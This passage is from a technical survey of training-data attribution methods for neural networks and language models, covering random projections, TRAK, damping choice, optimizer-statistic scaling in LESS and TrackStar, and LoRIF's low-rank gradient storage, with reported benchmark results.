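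The total $k_i k_o$ therefore grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. It also grows with the product of the two factors' effective dimensions, which can be much larger than the effective dimension of $H$. For example, if $\lambda = 0.0001$ and both factors have eigenvalues $1/j^2$, each factor has an effective dimension of 157. Their product is about 24,500, while the effective dimension of $H$ is about 900.

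LoGra doesn't quite meet this theorem's assumptions, because its curvature matrix isn't a Kronecker product. The theory also doesn't extend to EK-FAC, whose corrected eigenvalues break the product structure.

### Experiments on small models

*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* tests these predictions on two digit classifiers and a ResNet-9 image classifier, each with 5,000 training and 500 test examples. The projections were sparse, and each result combined five random draws. The eigenvalues fell quickly in all three cases. Errors began to shrink once $k$ was comparable to $d_\lambda$, and leakage declined quickly as $k$ grew.

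The damping that minimized compression error did not give the best linear datamodeling score (LDS), which usually came from an intermediate value. Heavy damping keeps projected scores close to the full scores, but the full scores may then predict retraining poorly. At the intermediate value, a projection with 10 to 100 times $d_\lambda$ coordinates, where $d_\lambda$ is the effective dimension, was enough to come close to the best attainable LDS. With an effective dimension of 155, the upper end of that range would be 15,500 coordinates, three times the rank in these experiments. The savings should be clearer in larger data sets if their eigenvalues fall just as quickly.

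### TRAK

TRAK, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced in *TRAK* (2023), made this kind of projected score popular. It approximates a neural network near its trained weights by a logistic regression whose input features are gradients. For each training example, let $p_i$ be the probability of the correct label and $\phi_i$ the projected gradient of the log-odds $\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. With the vectors $\phi_i$ as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, the score from one model is

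$$\phi_q^\top (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i) .$$

The factor $1-p_i$ converts a log-odds gradient into a loss gradient. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is a simplified Gauss-Newton matrix that omits the exact version's weight of $p_i(1-p_i)$ on each example. In a test on pictures of cats and dogs, omitting these weights raised the LDS from 0.403 to 0.499, while removing the inverse matrix lowered it to 0.056.

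TRAK averages over several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data. It averages the factor $1-p_i$ separately from the part with the inverse matrix, then multiplies the two averages. With 4,000 coordinates, a single model had an LDS of 0.096 on the cats and dogs, compared with about 0.5 for 100 models in similar tests. But 100 models would require storing 400,000 numbers per example. Using several checkpoints from each training run saves training time but not storage. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five runs scored 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs.

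Park and colleagues justify the projection by arguing that when the learning rate is small and the gradients stay fixed, training depends on the gradients only through their dot products. Choe and colleagues object that this argument is about training dynamics, which are only loosely related to influence scores. Small errors in the dot products also matter more as training continues, because directions with low curvature are learned last.

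### Why more coordinates can lower accuracy

On the cat-and-dog dataset, TRAK's LDS rose and then fell as the projection dimension $k$ increased. The best $k$ was larger when more models were averaged. Park and colleagues suggested that projecting to a small dimension acts as regularization.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, traced the drop to the lack of damping in TRAK's default settings. They varied $k$ and the damping $\lambda$ together and computed each LDS from 50 retrained models. At 8,192 coordinates, TRAK did poorly with little damping, but larger projections gave the best results when damping was well chosen. Both TRAK and LoGra became more sensitive to $\lambda$ as $k$ grew.

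The algebra supports this explanation. Apart from the factors $1-p_i$, TRAK's scores between training examples form the matrix $\Phi(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top$, which has rank $k$ and diagonal entries that average $k/N$. As $k$ approaches $N$, this matrix approaches the identity, in which every example influences only itself. Keeping $k$ small or adding damping prevents this.

A projection can also be too small. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analyse TRAK for models with fewer parameters than training examples. If the query is itself a training example, projection shrinks that example's score to about $k/p$ of its original value. Scores for an unrelated query shrink only to about $\sqrt{k/p}$ of their original values, so related examples become harder to distinguish from unrelated ones.

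They simulated a classifier with 200 parameters and divided the 5th percentile of the related scores by the 95th percentile of the unrelated ones. A ratio above 1 means that the two groups barely overlap:

| True effect | No projection | k = 150 | k = 100 | k = 50 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.66 | 1.49 | 1.42 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 0.42 |

In this setting the rank is at most 200, and more coordinates always helped. Large neural networks usually have many more parameters than training examples, so undamped scores can get worse as $k$ approaches $N$.

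Damping also mattered in later tests. In *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), the LDS of TRAK on image generators depended strongly on $\lambda$ but hardly differed between 4,096 and 32,768 coordinates. The effect of damping was mixed in *ARIA* (2026), which scored TRAK on several musical properties, with positive values being better. At 2,048 coordinates, a damping of 0.01 raised the score for fine-grained harmony from −5.5 to 1.3 but lowered the score for coarse-grained timbre from −3.7 to −7.9.

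### Tuning the damping

Choosing $\lambda$ by LDS requires retraining many models. Wang and colleagues propose a substitute that needs only the gradients of some sample queries. For each query, compute

$$\xi = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1 t_3}}, \qquad t_m = g_q^\top (H+\lambda I)^{-m} H g_q ,$$

then average $\xi$ over the queries and choose the $\lambda$ that brings the average closest to 0.5. The value of $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 when $\lambda$ is far above all the curvature. For a projected index, $PHP^\top$ and $Pg_q$ take the place of $H$ and $g_q$. After one eigendecomposition of the small matrix, trying another $\lambda$ takes very little computation.

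The theory behind this rule gives a condition under which more damping raises a quantity closely related to the LDS. One side of the condition is $\xi$, but the other depends on retrained models, so the threshold of 0.5 was chosen empirically. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. Across six combinations of model, data and projection size, the rule generally did much better than no damping and often came close to the best value. Setting $\lambda$ to a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues was unreliable.

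A sensible order is to choose $\lambda$ with the largest feasible projection, compute $d_\lambda$ from the same eigenvalues, and then reduce $k$ only as far as $d_\lambda$ allows. The choice of $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the projection matrix. TRAK's matrix has entries of variance 1 instead of $1/k$, which makes the projected curvature $k$ times larger. If a program adds damping to that curvature, doubling $k$ halves the damping's effect unless $\lambda$ doubles too.

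### The memory needed for the inverse

The projected curvature matrix has $k^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $k^3$ operations. With $k = 65{,}536$ coordinates and four bytes per number, the matrix takes up 17 GB. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 224 linear layers in its transformer blocks, so keeping 4,096 numbers per layer gives about 918,000 coordinates. A single curvature matrix for all of them would take up 3.4 TB.

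Most systems for large models therefore build a separate matrix for each layer. The 224 small matrices take up 15 GB in total, and inverting them requires about 50,000 times less arithmetic than inverting the large one. Each layer's projection only has to be large enough for that layer's effective dimension. However, the scores leave out curvature between layers, and larger projections can't remove the resulting error.

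This error may help explain why TRAK retrieved far more of the right documents than LoGra in tests by Yu and colleagues. Both methods used 126,976 coordinates, but TRAK's curvature matrix covered all layers at once, while LoGra treated each layer separately. LoGra's two-sided projection is also noisier, so the tests don't show how much of the gap comes from the curvature matrix. A joint matrix of that size would take 64 GB, compared with 130 MB for LoGra's separate ones. When there are fewer training examples than coordinates, solving an equivalent $N \times N$ system avoids the large matrix. For larger data sets, a program can keep only the leading eigenvectors, as LoRIF does, or rescale each coordinate separately.

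## Scaling gradients by optimizer statistics

Rescaling a gradient entry by entry requires an estimate of each entry's typical size, which the optimizer that trained the model has usually computed already. Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient, called the second moment. Adafactor, a variant that saves memory, keeps a compressed version. Several attribution methods divide each entry of a gradient by the square root of its second moment.

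### Matching the training updates or the curvature

Write $V_j$ for the second moment of parameter $j$. Leaving momentum aside, an Adam step on example $z_i$ moves that parameter by $-\eta\, g_{i,j}/\sqrt{V_j}$. To first order, the query loss then changes by

$$-\eta \sum_j \frac{g_{q,j}\, g_{i,j}}{\sqrt{V_j}} .$$

This adapts the gradient dot product to the optimizer that training actually used. It divides only the training gradient.

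Curvature leads to a different formula. The diagonal entry of $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top$ for parameter $j$ is that parameter's mean squared gradient, which $V_j$ estimates. Keeping only the diagonal, with no damping, gives the influence score

$$\sum_j \frac{g_{q,j}\, g_{i,j}}{V_j} = \sum_j \frac{g_{q,j}}{\sqrt{V_j}} \cdot \frac{g_{i,j}}{\sqrt{V_j}} ,$$

which divides both gradients. Chang and colleagues give both reasons for the scaling in their method, TrackStar. Because TrackStar scales both sides, only the curvature argument fits it exactly.

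In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1, examples A and B had dot products of 2 and 1 with the query. Scaling one side changes these to 0.2 and 1, and scaling both sides gives 0.02 and 1, the exact influence scores.

The scores are exact only because that curvature matrix is diagonal. If two parameters each have a second moment of 1 and their gradients have a correlation of 0.9, diagonal scaling leaves the gradients unchanged, whereas the inverse of the full matrix would give the direction $(1,-1)$ 19 times the weight of $(1,1)$.

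The optimizer squares the average gradient of each batch, so its second moments also differ from the diagonal. If a parameter's per-example gradients have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, batches of $B$ examples give $\mu^2 + \sigma^2/B$ instead of $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$. Where $\mu$ is near zero, this only divides $V_j$ by $B$, which doesn't affect a ranking. Parameters whose gradients have the same sign for most examples get a relatively larger $V_j$, and so less weight.

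### The full Adam direction in LESS

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, use Adam's complete update to choose data for fine-tuning. Adam also keeps a running average of the gradient itself, the first moment $m$. Leaving out corrections for the first few steps and a small constant, the update direction for candidate $i$ is

$$\Gamma_i = \frac{\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\, g_i}{\sqrt{\beta_2 V + (1-\beta_2)\, g_i^2}} ,$$

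where all operations are elementwise and the usual settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. The LESS score is the cosine between $\Gamma_i$ and the unscaled query gradient, added up over several checkpoints with the learning rates as weights. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) uses the same one-sided scaling.

The first moment $m$ is the same for every candidate, so in a dot product it would add nearly the same amount to each score and hardly affect the ranking. In a cosine it also changes the length and direction of $\Gamma_i$, so a candidate with a very small gradient gets a score that depends mostly on $m$.

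Including the candidate's own gradient in the denominator limits outliers, whereas dividing by a fixed $\sqrt{V}$ does not. With the usual settings and no momentum, an entry of $\Gamma_i$ can't exceed $0.1/\sqrt{0.001} \approx 3.2$, however large the gradient entry is.

Xia and colleagues use cosines because they average the loss over the tokens of a response. Short responses then tend to have longer gradients, and dot products would favour them. The procedure has three steps:

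1. Fine-tune small adapter matrices on a random 5 per cent of the data for four epochs, saving a checkpoint after each. This short run supplies $m$ and $V$.
2. At each checkpoint, compute $\Gamma_i$ for all 270,000 or so candidates and project it to 8,192 numbers with random signs.
3. For a new task, average the projected gradients of a few example questions, score every candidate, and keep the top 5 per cent.

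Step 2 took 48 hours on one A100 GPU and produced an index of 17.7 GB, or two bytes per number. Step 3 took less than a minute. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on different selections. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams, TydiQA has questions in nine languages, and BBH tests reasoning.

| Training data | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |
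| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| 5% chosen by BM25 | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| 5% chosen by LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |

Across three models and these three tests, LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons and training on the full data set in five. Data chosen with Llama-2-7B's gradients also worked about as well for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B as data chosen with their own gradients. Picking 13,500 useful examples evidently doesn't require precise scores for the particular model being trained.

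It is unclear how much the Adam correction contributes. Without the short training run, average accuracy fell from 49.3 to 46.2, barely above the 46.0 for random selection. But that comparison used different weights as well as plain gradients, since no optimizer statistics were available, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing Adam correction alone.

### Why a general scaling breaks the outer product

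Two-sided projection is efficient because a linear layer's gradient is a sum of outer products, one per token. Dividing by Adam's second moments destroys that form. For a single token, the gradient entry in row $r$ and column $c$ is $\delta_r a_c$. With $S_{rc} = 1/\sqrt{V_{rc}}$, the scaled entry is $\delta_r S_{rc}\, a_c$, and the whole matrix is

$$\operatorname{diag}(\delta)\; S\; \operatorname{diag}(a) .$$

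If $\delta$ and $a$ have no zero entries, the two diagonal matrices are invertible, so the scaled gradient has the same rank as $S$. The scaled gradient is then an outer product only if $S$ is also an outer product.

For example, let $a = \delta = (1,1)$, which gives a gradient of all ones, and let the second moments be 1 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere. The scaled gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

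Its determinant is 0.75, while every 2-by-2 outer product has determinant zero.

Scaling after projection isn't possible either, because each projected number mixes all the parameters of the layer. The program therefore has to form the full weight gradient, divide it entry by entry, and only then project it. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a 512-token passage and a projection to 64 dimensions per side, this takes about 9.7 billion multiply-adds, compared with 0.27 billion for projecting the factors. The program also has to hold 16.8 million numbers per example in memory while it processes the layer.

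### Adafactor's row and column scaling

Adafactor avoids this problem because of how it saves memory. For each weight matrix it keeps only the average squared gradient of each row, $R_r$, and of each column, $C_c$. PyTorch's *Adafactor* page gives the equivalent formula with sums. The estimated second moment is

$$\hat V_{rc} = \frac{R_r\, C_c}{\bar R} ,$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean of the row averages. Its inverse square root splits into a factor for the row and a factor for the column, so

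$$\sum_t \frac{\delta_{t,r}\, a_{t,c}}{\sqrt{\hat V_{rc}}} = \sum_t \left(\sqrt{\frac{\bar R}{R_r}}\;\delta_{t,r}\right)\left(\frac{a_{t,c}}{\sqrt{C_c}}\right) .$$

The right-hand side is again a sum of outer products. The program scales each token's output gradient and input activation, then projects them as usual. In the layer above, this adds 8,192 multiplications per token, or 4.2 million for the passage. The program stores 8,192 numbers for the statistics instead of 16.8 million.

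The estimate can be poor when a single parameter has an unusual second moment. If every second moment in that layer is 1 except for one that is a million, Adafactor's estimate for the outlier is about 57,000, which makes its scaled gradient four times too large. The other 8,190 parameters in its row and column get an estimate of 231 instead of 1, which makes their scaled gradients 15 times too small.

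If the model was trained with Adafactor, training used these same estimates, so they still describe its updates correctly. They are less accurate as a measure of curvature.

### How current libraries handle Adam

Bergson, an attribution library from the research group EleutherAI, forms the full gradient for Adam, divides it and then projects it. For Adafactor it scales the two factors instead, which uses less GPU memory, according to Bergson's *Gradient Preprocessing* page. The library can convert Adam's second moments to Adafactor's form by averaging over rows and columns. Its code for collecting gradients during training did this automatically, but a change proposed in December 2025 would keep Adam's full matrix.

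Users also have to supply the statistics. Bergson can read them from saved Adam, 8-bit Adam or Adafactor states, but developers often publish a model's weights without its optimizer state. Users can instead average squared gradients over a sample of the data.

Dividing gradients by fixed second moments is linear, so for full gradients it makes no difference whether query gradients are averaged before or after scaling. The *Gradient Preprocessing* page warns against averaging first because it treats this scaling as non-linear. The order does matter after projection, and for the Adam direction in LESS, which is non-linear.

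dattri-LLM supports the full Adam direction and combines it with a random mask. Each entry the mask keeps still belongs to one parameter, whose first and second moments the program can look up. Keeping 8,192 entries takes 4.2 million multiply-adds for the layer and passage above, about 2,000 times fewer than forming the gradient.

Liu and colleagues tested such masks with AdamW-influence, a method that also follows each example's effect through later training steps. They averaged the scores from ten separate masks. Increasing each mask from 512 to 8,192 entries per layer improved accuracy on all three models, but attribution took two to three times as long.

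### TrackStar

TrackStar combines optimizer scaling with a two-sided projection and a projected curvature matrix. Each example's gradient becomes

$$\tilde g(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}} ,$$

with elementwise division, and the score is the cosine between $\tilde g(z_i)$ and $\tilde g(z_q)$. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the steps are:

1. Compute the loss gradient for all parameters except the token embeddings. A training passage contributes all its tokens, a query only those of the answer.
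2. Divide by the square root of Adafactor's second moments. T5X, the Google library used for training, keeps no first moment by default, so the full direction in LESS wasn't available.
3. Join the attention matrices of every four consecutive layers into one matrix, and do the same for the feed-forward matrices. This gives 16 matrices. Project each to 64 by 64, for a total of 65,536 numbers.
4. Multiply by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ has a separate 4,096-by-4,096 block for each of the 16 matrices.
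5. Divide the result by its length.

Scaling before projection lets TrackStar correct each parameter individually. The matrix $R$ can also suppress directions with large gradients, but at most 4,096 of them per block.

Computing cosines requires multiplying both vectors by $R^{-1/2}$, because a cosine also depends on each training vector's length after this correction. The cosine equals the influence score divided by the product of the square roots of the two examples' influence on themselves.

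The matrix $R$ is a mixture,

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{query}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{train}} ,$$

of second-moment matrices from the queries and from the training examples. With $R_{\text{train}}$ alone, many of the top results merely imitated the wording of the question template. Adding $R_{\text{query}}$ reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common. It can't replace $R_{\text{train}}$ completely, because it would then give far too much weight to directions that are rare among the queries, and with few queries it may have no inverse.

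Chang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ so that the 1,000th-largest singular values of the two terms were roughly equal, which suppresses about 1,000 task-specific directions. This gave $\alpha = 0.90$ for short Wikipedia sentences and $\alpha = 0.99$ for C4, whose longer passages have larger gradients.

The mixture makes part of the index depend on the task. The stored vectors can stay as they are after step 3, but each new $R$ requires a new correction and a new length for every training vector. For each vector, this takes as much arithmetic as comparing it with 4,096 queries, but far less than recomputing the gradient.

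### What each correction contributes

Chang and colleagues tested 5,415 factual queries, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", with the correct answer as the target. The candidates were 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, and on average 2.5 of them state a given fact. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact. Recall is the share of queries with at least one such sentence in the top ten. The tail-patch scores are averages over the top ten results, with a separate training step for each result. Gecko is a text-embedding model that, like BM25, doesn't use the language model's gradients.

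| Method | MRR | Recall | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, no correction | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.35% |
| Cosine | 0.266 | 0.358 | 0.65% |
| Cosine, $R_{\text{train}}$ | 0.290 | 0.399 | 0.85% |
| Cosine, optimizer scaling | 0.300 | 0.413 | 0.71% |
| Cosine, optimizer scaling and $R_{\text{train}}$ | 0.295 | 0.406 | 0.87% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | 0.90% |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | 0.41% |
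| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | 0.31% |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | – | 0.52% |

Normalizing the length accounts for two-thirds of TrackStar's gain in MRR over the plain dot product. Optimizer scaling helps when it is the only correction besides length normalization, but adds almost nothing once $R_{\text{train}}$ is used. The mixed matrix helps more. No test used the mixed matrix without optimizer scaling, so the results don't show that TrackStar needs the scaling.

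Chang and colleagues were surprised that cosines had higher tail-patch scores, because normalization discards information about the size of an example's effect. They conclude that normalization removes noise. The optimizer may also explain the result, because Adafactor in T5X by default shrinks any update whose root-mean-square size exceeds 1. If most single-example steps exceed that limit, they end up with about the same length, and their effect depends mainly on direction, as a cosine does.

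In a replication by Chang and colleagues, enlarging the candidate pool from 300 distractors per query to all 19.6 million sentences also lowered TRAK's MRR from 0.401 to 0.001. Much of the failure came from multiplying each example's score by one averaged factor $1-\bar p$ instead of weighting each token by its own $1-p_t$. In a separate comparison, that choice alone lowered MRR from 0.122 to 0.001.

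Chang and colleagues also tried log-odds gradients, with each token weighted by $1-p_t$. The MRR was 0.293, compared with 0.295 for ordinary loss gradients. The weighting turns the log-odds gradient back into the loss gradient, so this result doesn't contradict the large gains that Yu and colleagues found with log-odds.

### Searching all of C4

TrackStar then scored all 365 million C4 passages for the same queries, with no prefiltering. C4 has no labels for facts, so a language model judged whether each retrieved passage stated the fact. A manual check found that 13 per cent of its positive judgements and 11 per cent of its negative ones were wrong.

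| Method | MRR | Recall | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, optimizer scaling | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.04% |
| Cosine, optimizer scaling | 0.252 | 0.393 | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | 2.11% |
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.826 | 0.54% |

Optimizer scaling without normalization failed almost completely because long, irrelevant passages had the largest gradients. Scaling each parameter's gradient separately doesn't correct for differences in overall gradient norm between passages.

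BM25 was much better at finding passages that state a fact, but one training step on TrackStar's results raised the answer's probability about 2.5 times as much as a step on BM25's. On the Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's results raised it more than the labelled sentences did. Chang and colleagues conclude that the text that states a fact is often not the text that most affects the model's answer.

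Part of TrackStar's advantage may come from passages that make the answer more likely whatever the question. About 62 per cent of its results contained at least part of the answer's name. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of *Présent*, one of the top results was a web page repeating "Sorry, this entry is only available in" followed by lists of languages that included English. Training on such a page could raise the probability of "English" after many questions, and that increase would count as a success under the tail-patch score. Other results were indirect evidence, such as a birthplace in Amsterdam for a question about someone's native language.

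TrackStar does less well when evaluated by retraining. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) released the first open implementation of TrackStar in *Bergson* and tested it on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, with 50 queries and 400 retrained models. Its linear datamodeling score was 0.184, compared with 0.257 for EK-FAC and 0.983 for MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run.

Quirke and colleagues consider TrackStar's result consistent with its compression of gradients to 1,024 numbers per weight matrix, while EK-FAC used full gradients. Normalization may also have lowered the datamodeling score, because that score adds up the effects of many examples and cosines omit the size of each effect.

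TrackStar's MRR and tail-patch scores had begun to level off at 65,536 coordinates for the models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, but not for the 8-billion-parameter model. Scoring one query against that model's 87 TB index takes about 24 trillion multiply-adds, roughly as many as computing the gradients of two average passages, so most of the work in a search is reading the stored vectors.

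## Storing projected gradients as low-rank factors

LoGra and TrackStar store each projected gradient as a set of small matrices. A matrix that is close to an outer product can be approximated by two vectors, which take far less space. LoRIF (Li et al.) stores these vectors instead and uses some of the saved space for a larger projection.

### Three meanings of "low-rank"

Papers on gradient compression use the term for three different things:

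- The projection: LoGra's added path multiplies by two thin matrices, which makes it cheap to apply. The result for each example is still a full grid of numbers.
- One example's gradient: a layer's gradient is a sum of outer products, one per token. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, prove that its rank is therefore at most the number of tokens.
- The whole collection: stack the flattened gradients of all examples as the rows of a matrix $G$. If a few singular values of $G$ are much larger than the rest, most of the curvature lies in a few directions.

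Low rank in each example's gradient doesn't imply low rank in the collection $G$, or vice versa. If every gradient were a different random outer product, each would have rank one, but enough of them would span the whole space. If every gradient were a multiple of the identity matrix, each would have full rank, but $G$ would have rank one. LoRIF relies on both kinds of low rank and handles them in separate steps.

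The number of tokens doesn't usefully limit the rank for long passages, since a 512-token passage can easily give a 128-by-128 matrix of full rank. Low-rank factors can still approximate that matrix well if a few singular values dominate. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) measures this with an "effective rank", which is small in that case.

One possible cause is that the tokens of a passage have similar activations. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) shows that in a randomly initialized transformer, if a few directions dominate the activations entering a block, a few also dominate those inside it. But that result covers only untrained models, and activations are only one of the two vectors in each outer product.

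### Factoring one gradient

Let $M_i$ be the projected gradient of example $i$ in one layer, with 128 rows and 128 columns. LoRIF approximates it by $u_i v_i^\top$, using power iteration:

1. Start with a random vector $v$.
2. Compute $u = M_i v$ and scale it to length 1.
3. Compute $v = M_i^\top u$, and return to step 2.

Each round multiplies the ratio of the second singular component to the first by $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$. If the second singular value is half the first, eight rounds shrink this ratio 65,536-fold. Li and colleagues use eight rounds for a single pair of vectors. For a rank-$c$ approximation, they iterate $c$ vectors together, keep them orthogonal and use 16 rounds.

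With $c = 1$, the index stores $128 + 128 = 256$ numbers instead of 16,384, a 64-fold reduction. Rank $c$ takes $256c$ numbers, so there is no reduction at $c = 64$. Unlike the exact token vectors, the factors don't grow with the length of the passage.

The dot product of two factored gradients is $(u_q^\top u_i)(v_q^\top v_i)$, which takes about 256 multiply-adds instead of 16,384. Factoring the query gradient saves arithmetic but no disk space. Systems that recompute the training gradients factor only the query gradients, so that more of them fit in memory, as in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024).

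### The inverse without the large matrix

A larger projection also needs a larger curvature matrix. GPT-2 small has layers with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs. Reducing each side to a quarter of its size leaves 147,456 coordinates, and the curvature matrix for one such layer would take 87 GB.

LoRIF never builds it. A randomized algorithm finds the $r$ largest singular values $\sigma_j$ of $G$ and their directions $e_j$, rebuilding the rows of $G$ in batches from the stored factors. With the directions as the columns of a matrix $E$ and the singular values on the diagonal of $\Sigma$, the curvature is roughly $E\Sigma^2E^\top$. The Woodbury identity then gives the inverse:

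$$(E\Sigma^2E^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}I - \frac{1}{\lambda^2}E\left(\Sigma^{-2} + \frac{1}{\lambda}I\right)^{-1}E^\top .$$

The matrix inside the brackets is diagonal, so inverting it is trivial. The influence score becomes

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\, g_q^\top g_i - \sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_j^2+\lambda}\,(e_j^\top g_q)(e_j^\top g_i)\right] ,$$

which is a dot product minus a correction for the directions of high curvature. For the layer above, $E$ takes 2.4 GB with $r = 4{,}096$.

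The formula correctly divides by $\sigma_j^2 + \lambda$ along each retained direction, but it divides by $\lambda$ alone along discarded directions, as if their curvature were zero. If we set $\lambda = 1$ in the earlier two-parameter example, where the curvatures are 100 and 1, keeping only the first direction leaves A's score at 0.02 but raises B's from 0.5 to 1.

Li and colleagues argue that such errors matter little, because training gradients have small components along the discarded directions. On GPT-2, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) levelled off while $r$ was still far below the number of coordinates, even though the top 10 per cent of directions accounted for less than half of the gradients' total squared length.

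LoGra sets its damping term $\lambda$ to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue, while LoRIF uses a tenth of the mean of only the leading eigenvalues, so its $\lambda$ is larger. LoGra is sensitive to damping, so this choice could account for some of the difference in their scores. The released LoRIF code instead uses half the mean of all eigenvalues, which was more stable as $r$ changed.

### Results on GPT-2

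The times are for 487 queries against 232,585 training sequences. The LDS values have 95 per cent intervals of about ±0.01.

| Method | Projected size, 768-by-768 layer | Rank kept | LDS | Index | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, recomputing gradients | – | – | 0.394 | – | 20 hours |
| Dot product | 96 × 96 | all | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 s |
| LoGra | 96 × 96 | all | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
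| LoRIF | 192 × 192 | 32 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra | 48 × 48 | all | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF | 192 × 192 | 1 | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 26 s |
| LoGra | 24 × 24 | all | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 s |
| LoRIF | 48 × 48 | 1 | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 3 s |

In the two smaller settings, LoRIF matches LoGra with an index almost nine times smaller. The most accurate version of LoRIF saves only 11 per cent of the disk space and answers queries more slowly. It also takes about six hours to prepare, compared with 37 minutes for LoGra, mostly because of the larger decomposition.

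LoRIF did much better than FactGraSS at equal storage. The better of two FactGraSS variants scored 0.097 with 16.6 GiB and 0.056 with 4.1 GiB. Heo and colleagues later reported higher accuracy than LoRIF's at equal storage, although their version of LoRIF kept only 256 curvature directions.

Li and colleagues also timed the two compression steps at a fixed projection of 96 by 96, with 1,000 queries. Rank-one storage cut LoGra's time from 211 seconds, most of it spent loading, to 11. Adding the truncated decomposition cut it to 7, a thirtyfold speed-up overall. However, their ablation lists 73 seconds for what appears to be the 11-second configuration, despite using fewer queries, so each step's share of the speed-up is uncertain. Rank-one storage also lowered the LDS at this projection size from 0.312 to 0.187, even with the full inverse.

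### More dimensions or a higher rank

The next table keeps the projection at 192 by 192 and varies the rank.

| Rank kept | Index | LDS, r = 4,096 | LDS, r = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.6 GiB | 0.207 | – |
| 16 | 256 GiB | – | 0.306 |
| 32 | 511 GiB | – | 0.343 |
| all | 2,298 GiB | 0.353 | 0.388 |

Without factoring, the score is very close to EK-FAC's 0.394, so the projection and the truncated curvature barely reduce it here. Factoring causes nearly all of the loss, and rank-one factors reduce the score by 41 per cent.

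Rank one is still the better choice when disk space is limited. LoRIF scores 0.207 with rank one at 192 by 192, and the index takes 16.6 GiB. A rank-four index at 48 by 48 would take the same space but could hardly score higher, because even complete 48-by-48 matrices score only about 0.21.

A one-token gradient is an outer product, and projecting it on both sides gives another outer product, so storing the result as two factors adds no error beyond that of the projection. If the gradient has length 1 and is projected to $d$ dimensions per side, the standard error of its dot product with itself is about $2/\sqrt{d}$. A complete 48-by-48 matrix takes 2,304 numbers and has an error of 0.29, while the factors of a 192-by-192 projection take 384 numbers and have an error of 0.14. Halving the error takes 16 times as much storage with complete matrices but only four times as much with factors.

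Real gradients aren't single outer products, so part of the error comes from components that the factorization drops, which using more projection dimensions can't recover. On GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the rank-one approximation kept only 30 to 39 per cent of a gradient's squared length on average, and rank four kept 49 to 68 per cent. Gradients from Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, were easier to compress, with 55 to 74 per cent kept at rank one. The models also differ in architecture and training data, so size may not explain the difference.

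Li and colleagues recommend using the largest feasible projection and the smallest rank, then as many curvature directions as memory allows. A higher rank is worth the extra storage only when the projection can't be made larger.

### Larger models

For OLMo-3, the index covers 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, and for Apertus 3.8 million. The times are for 1,000 queries.

| Model and method | Reduction per side | Tail-patch | Index | Time |
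|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGra | 128-fold | 0.55% | 1,639 GiB | 782 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF | 128-fold | 0.50% | 81 GiB | 36 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF | 16-fold | 0.99% | 647 GiB | 470 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoGra | 512-fold | 0.18% | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF | 256-fold | 0.26% | 334 GiB | 223 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF | 64-fold | 0.39% | 1,335 GiB | 844 s |

All the LoRIF results here use rank one. On OLMo-3, at the same projection size, factoring makes the index 20 times smaller, and the drop in tail-patch score is within the uncertainty. The larger projection gives nearly double LoGra's score. LoGra would need about 100 TiB to store complete matrices of that size.

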